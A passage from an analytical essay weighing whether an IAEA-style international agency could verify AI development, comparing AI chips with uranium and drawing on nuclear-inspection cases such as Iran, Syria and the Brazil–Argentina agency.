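If racing alone is instead worth 5, the country does better by racing whether or not its rival races. Seeing what the rival does then helps only if cheating provokes a response. Suppose the scores are monthly, the agreement covers 24 months, and the rival starts racing as soon as it discovers the cheating. The cheating country gains 1 point for each month before discovery and loses 2 for each month after, so it benefits from cheating only if discovery takes more than 16 months.

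Inspectors could easily meet that deadline for a new data centre, but Brundage worries about faster changes. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. Brundage thinks some specific but important changes in AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities might also take months. An annual report would come too late to help with the fast changes. It would also fail if a lead of a few months were enough to win permanently, because the cheat would no longer care about being discovered.

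The word "only" in the premise is too strong. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without a right to inspect Soviet laboratories, partly because it saw little military use for such weapons. Governments expect much more from AI, so they are less likely to give up an advantage without inspections.

Better information doesn't always lead to restraint either. In the late 1950s, American politicians feared that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Being able to see a rival's restraint makes an agreement possible, but only if both sides want one.

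### Chips and uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and more of either can produce something more powerful. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes a more careful comparison, in which a chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium because it does the processing. The data centre corresponds to the enrichment plant, data to the uranium, and the trained model to the enriched product.

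This version is less encouraging for an inspectorate. IAEA inspectors mainly count nuclear material, and they have much weaker rights over centrifuges. An AI inspectorate would have to count machines, because the product is a computer file that anyone with access can copy.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, for one bomb | About 37,600 H100s for 90 days, for one run of 10^26 FLOP |
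| Owners | States and licensed plant operators | Mostly private companies, many of which rent chips to others |
| Decay | Remains usable for thousands of years or more and emits radiation | Out of date within years and emits no radiation |
| Substitutes | Very few | Older chips in larger numbers, rented chips, copies of finished models |
| Everyday use | Ordinary reactor fuel is too weakly enriched for a bomb | The same chip can train a frontier model or answer customers' questions |

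The chip figure in the first row assumes the average speed that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1. The large number of chips makes an inspector's job easier in one respect, because a thief who took 1% of the 37,600 would need almost 25 years to complete the same run with them. Losing 8 kg from a large plutonium plant would be much more dangerous. But a developer with half as many chips can run them for twice as long, whereas a bomb needs the same amount of plutonium however long the builder is willing to wait.

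Few companies can make the chips. Sastry and colleagues report that each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chip production depend on a single company. Brundage thinks chip supply is much easier to monitor, since there is one TSMC (the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips) and one ASML (the Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing them), but nine nuclear powers. The comparison with equipment suppliers is fairer, because nuclear powers are users of the technology, and it also suggests that chips are easier to monitor.

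Their location would also make inspection easier. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. An inspectorate could cover most of it by working in those two countries, but only if both let it in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that even then, some chips may be in secret military facilities or among ordinary computers.

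Customs officers use radiation to find smuggled nuclear material, and inspectors use it to identify what is in a container. Chips cannot be detected or identified this way. However, a hidden stock of chips becomes steadily less useful compared with newer ones, whereas plutonium stays dangerous for many generations. Control over new chips therefore becomes more effective the longer it lasts, provided that nobody else learns to make the chips.

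According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), chips are easier to manage than uranium because makers can build controls into them. For example, a chip could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. That would be an advantage, but governments can't yet rely on such controls against a determined state.

### Substitutes for a large data centre

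The nuclear comparison is weakest on whether the controlled input has substitutes. Sastry and colleagues point out that knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has rarely been enough to build one, because the material is so hard to get. But anyone with moderate skill can download a published AI model's parameters and use or adapt the model without the chips that trained it. An inspectorate could account for every chip in the world and still have no control over a stolen or released model.

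A developer could also spread training across many small sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents. In one of these projects, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, which makes the training harder to recognise from network traffic. By the usual rule of thumb, training this 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Nobody has shown that this approach works for frontier models, but it would be risky for an inspectorate to assume that it never will.

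Splitting a run on paper is easier. Ansari cites a RAND model in which a developer disguises the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP, much as criminals divide bank deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. Cloud companies would have to share information about customers to detect the split.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, doubts that governments can control the spread of AI. He told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely. He said that developers may keep their most advanced work secret, and that AI spreads quickly, has a huge number of users, often has both civilian and military uses, and can be built into many other systems. He considered a comprehensive ban practically impossible to verify.

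Most of Kozyulin's reasons concern finished models, and he is probably right about those. No inspectorate could follow every copy of a model that people can run on their own computers. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips at sites that use a lot of power, so the number of users matters much less at that stage. His point about secrecy also applies to training, and is a good reason to doubt any system that depends on developers' own descriptions.

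### Gains in efficiency

Physics sets a lower limit on the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, but there is no known comparable limit on the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and researchers keep finding ways to use less.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute required for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that continued, a capability that took 37,600 H100s for 90 days would take 4,700 after two years and about 590 after four. Across Epoch's range, the four-year figure would be between about 50 and 3,500. Better chips, which these figures don't account for, would reduce the number further.

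Belfield would raise the reporting threshold over time, whereas *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that inspectors may have to monitor more and more compute as dangerous work requires less of it. The right approach depends on which models are dangerous. If only the most capable ones are, a rising threshold makes sense, because developers keep building larger data centres. In 2024, Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing 5 GW. But if a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, is dangerous whoever has it, the threshold has to fall each year until it covers universities and small firms.

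Control over chips can at most gain time, as in the RAND plan, whereas uranium accounting has no such time limit. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the time gained to build defences with the more powerful computers that governments can still supervise.

### What an international body would add

Regulators can already talk to each other. Belfield describes a network of AI safety institutes from ten countries and the EU, whose members could, for instance, tell one another when a company planned to start training a model. A shared office would simplify the exchange among many regulators, since 20 regulators form 190 pairs. But very few countries have a frontier developer, and the United States and China need only one channel between them.

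Ansari discusses an intermediate arrangement modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which works without a treaty. Its members agree on rules against money laundering and review how well each country applies them. Countries take the reviews seriously because banks become wary of those the task force publicly lists as poor performers. A similar group for AI could set a common reporting form and examine national regulators. Belfield also expects companies to prefer one set of questions to a dozen different ones.

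Neither arrangement gives much to countries without frontier developers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Users around the world lost a service because of a decision their governments had no part in and little means of assessing. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, makes this complaint more generally. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration supporting a UN convention on AI safeguards.

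Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed that convention. He cited the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification. The distinction is useful because existing organisations can write standards, but rivals have no neutral inspectors for AI.

Even that isn't a decisive argument for a worldwide agency, because two countries can inspect each other. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, created a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. The United States and China could do something similar, but other countries would then have to trust two governments that might share an interest in hiding a problem. Brazil and Argentina met that concern by letting the IAEA inspect as well.

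An international body that only forwarded national reports would therefore add convenience and wider access, but little trust. The main advantage of an international body over a network of regulators would come from staff who could judge for themselves whether the reports were true.

### Joining and consequences

The chip imports that Belfield would offer to members might tempt most countries, but not the United States, which already controls much of the supply. The imports might attract China, whose developers can't freely buy the best American chips. But the United States would then have to relax its export controls in return for inspections, which it hasn't offered to do.

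Wasil uses three cases to examine what happens after states join. Iran accepted strict limits and inspections under the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States left in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was complying. In 2021 the members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons body, suspended some of Syria's rights, while Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher action in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but Wasil found no official OPCW investigation of Russia's conduct.

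He draws three lessons from these cases. Inspectors provide facts that governments would otherwise struggle to agree on. Enforcement depends on the major powers, which can protect themselves and their allies. Compliance rises and falls with politics, so an AI agreement should aim to gain time for safety research instead of promising permanent control.

Events since Wasil wrote in November 2024 mostly support him. Inspectors still can't enter most of Iran's nuclear sites. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi proposed a gradual return in November 2026, but Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) found no timetable that Iran had accepted. Syria is more hopeful. In September Grossi said his agency had resolved its remaining questions about the Assad government's nuclear work with help from Syria's new authorities, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*.

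Deterrence depends on detection and punishment together:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of punishment if detected × cost of punishment

If a state would gain 10 units from cheating and lose 50 if punished, deterring it requires that the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of punishment after detection exceed 20%. If an ally's veto leaves only a 10% chance of punishment, even inspectors who catch every violation can't deter the state.

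Treaty drafters can partly get around the veto. Under the 2015 Iran deal, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help to restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. It made sanctions more likely but didn't make them effective. Russia and China disputed its validity, and Iran still didn't readmit inspectors to the bombed sites.

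Brundage supports an IAEA for AI but doesn't think it would be enough. Access and credibility, the two qualities he considers essential, didn't prevent the war in Iran. An AI agency wouldn't by itself tell governments what to do about a country that refused to follow the rules. Because everyone would have to agree to the rules, they might also be too modest to address the problem.

Brundage also expects difficulty with what he calls the last mile, the details that inspections don't easily settle. An agency could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but tracking the top 100 would be much harder, and the top 1,000 harder still. The agency also might not notice if a company switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down automated AI research. Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might eventually help, but thinks nobody knows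 which risks they would work for.

Consequences are easier to impose on companies than on states. The American order to Anthropic took two models offline under one country's laws, without a treaty or a vote. The most credible threats to a frontier company are therefore action by its own government and the loss of a large market. An international body would mainly supply evidence to the governments that can impose these consequences.

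### False assurance

A report that nobody can check may be worse than none if officials rely on it. Ansari warns that policies based on tools that don't yet work could create a false sense of security and delay better ones.

Suppose an official believes there is a 10% chance that a developer is hiding a large training run. The developer then files a declaration that doesn't mention one. If a developer hiding a run would have filed the same declaration, the official's estimate should stay at 10%. Now suppose inspectors would find a hidden run 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the estimate should fall to 0.04 ÷ 0.94, or about 4%.

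In practice, an unchecked declaration is worth somewhat more than this. A false statement can itself be an offence, which gives lawyers a reason to question it before filing and gives a whistleblower something specific to contradict. Some developers would also rather admit to a training run than lie about it. An agency could limit the danger by publishing how it checked each figure, much as the IAEA separates its conclusions about declared material from its broader conclusions about a whole country. A minister could still cite a clean report as proof that all is well, but the claim would be easier to challenge.

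### Entrenchment of the leaders

New rules often favor the companies that are already ahead, because they have the lawyers to comply and the influence to shape the rules. Whether a reporting requirement would do this depends mostly on its compute threshold. At Llama 3.1's training speed and the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek used in its accounts, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million, and a company that can spend that much can also afford to report on the run. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $160,000. A university department could afford that, but would find a long reporting form a real burden.

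Licences and limits on chips are more likely to entrench the leaders, because they can stop others from catching up. Gomes cites research that found public cloud sites offering AI chips in only 30 countries. For many of the other countries, downloading an open model and adapting it is the only practical way to build AI of their own. He argues that if governments restricted open models without offering an alternative, users would become more dependent on foreign cloud companies or move to unsupervised suppliers. Ansari cites a mathematical model in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging the rival country to develop its own chips.

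Officials could also abuse what they learn. Sastry and colleagues warn that detailed monitoring of computing threatens privacy and could concentrate power, so they recommend limiting by law what a regulator may ask for. A list of who owns every advanced chip would help an inspectorate, but a government could also use it to suppress its critics or help a favoured company.

Gomes still wants an international body with functions like the IAEA's. He would combine safeguards in the hardware with wide access to models, so that countries in the Global South would benefit from joining. This answers much of the objection but makes the agency more ambitious. It would have to provide computing power as well as collect reports, and the countries with the most chips would have to pay for much of it.

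### A reporting body or an inspectorate

The two kinds of institution depend on the premises to different degrees:

| Premise | Body that collects reports | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm across borders | A plausible risk is enough | Governments must agree that the risk is grave |
| Rivals must see each other | Not needed | Needed, at least between the leading states |
| A countable input | Not needed | Needed |
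| Something national regulators can't provide | Needed, though convenience and wider access may be enough | Needed, in the form of independent checks |
| Leading states join and breaches have consequences | Partial membership and ordinary fines may be enough | Needed in full |

A plausible cross-border risk and some benefit from sharing information are enough to justify a modest reporting body. Even if chips could not be counted, regulators could compare the reports and use them to ask better questions. A body that collected only energy figures for environmental purposes could be justified without claiming that AI is dangerous.

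The premises about rivals and chips matter once outside inspectors ask to enter a data centre. No government would let them in without expecting restraint from its rivals, and inspectors would have little to do if they couldn't count chips. Inspections also depend far more than reporting does on which countries join. A group of countries could require any company that sells AI in their markets to report its training runs, wherever those took place, but it couldn't send an inspector into a data centre in Texas without US consent.
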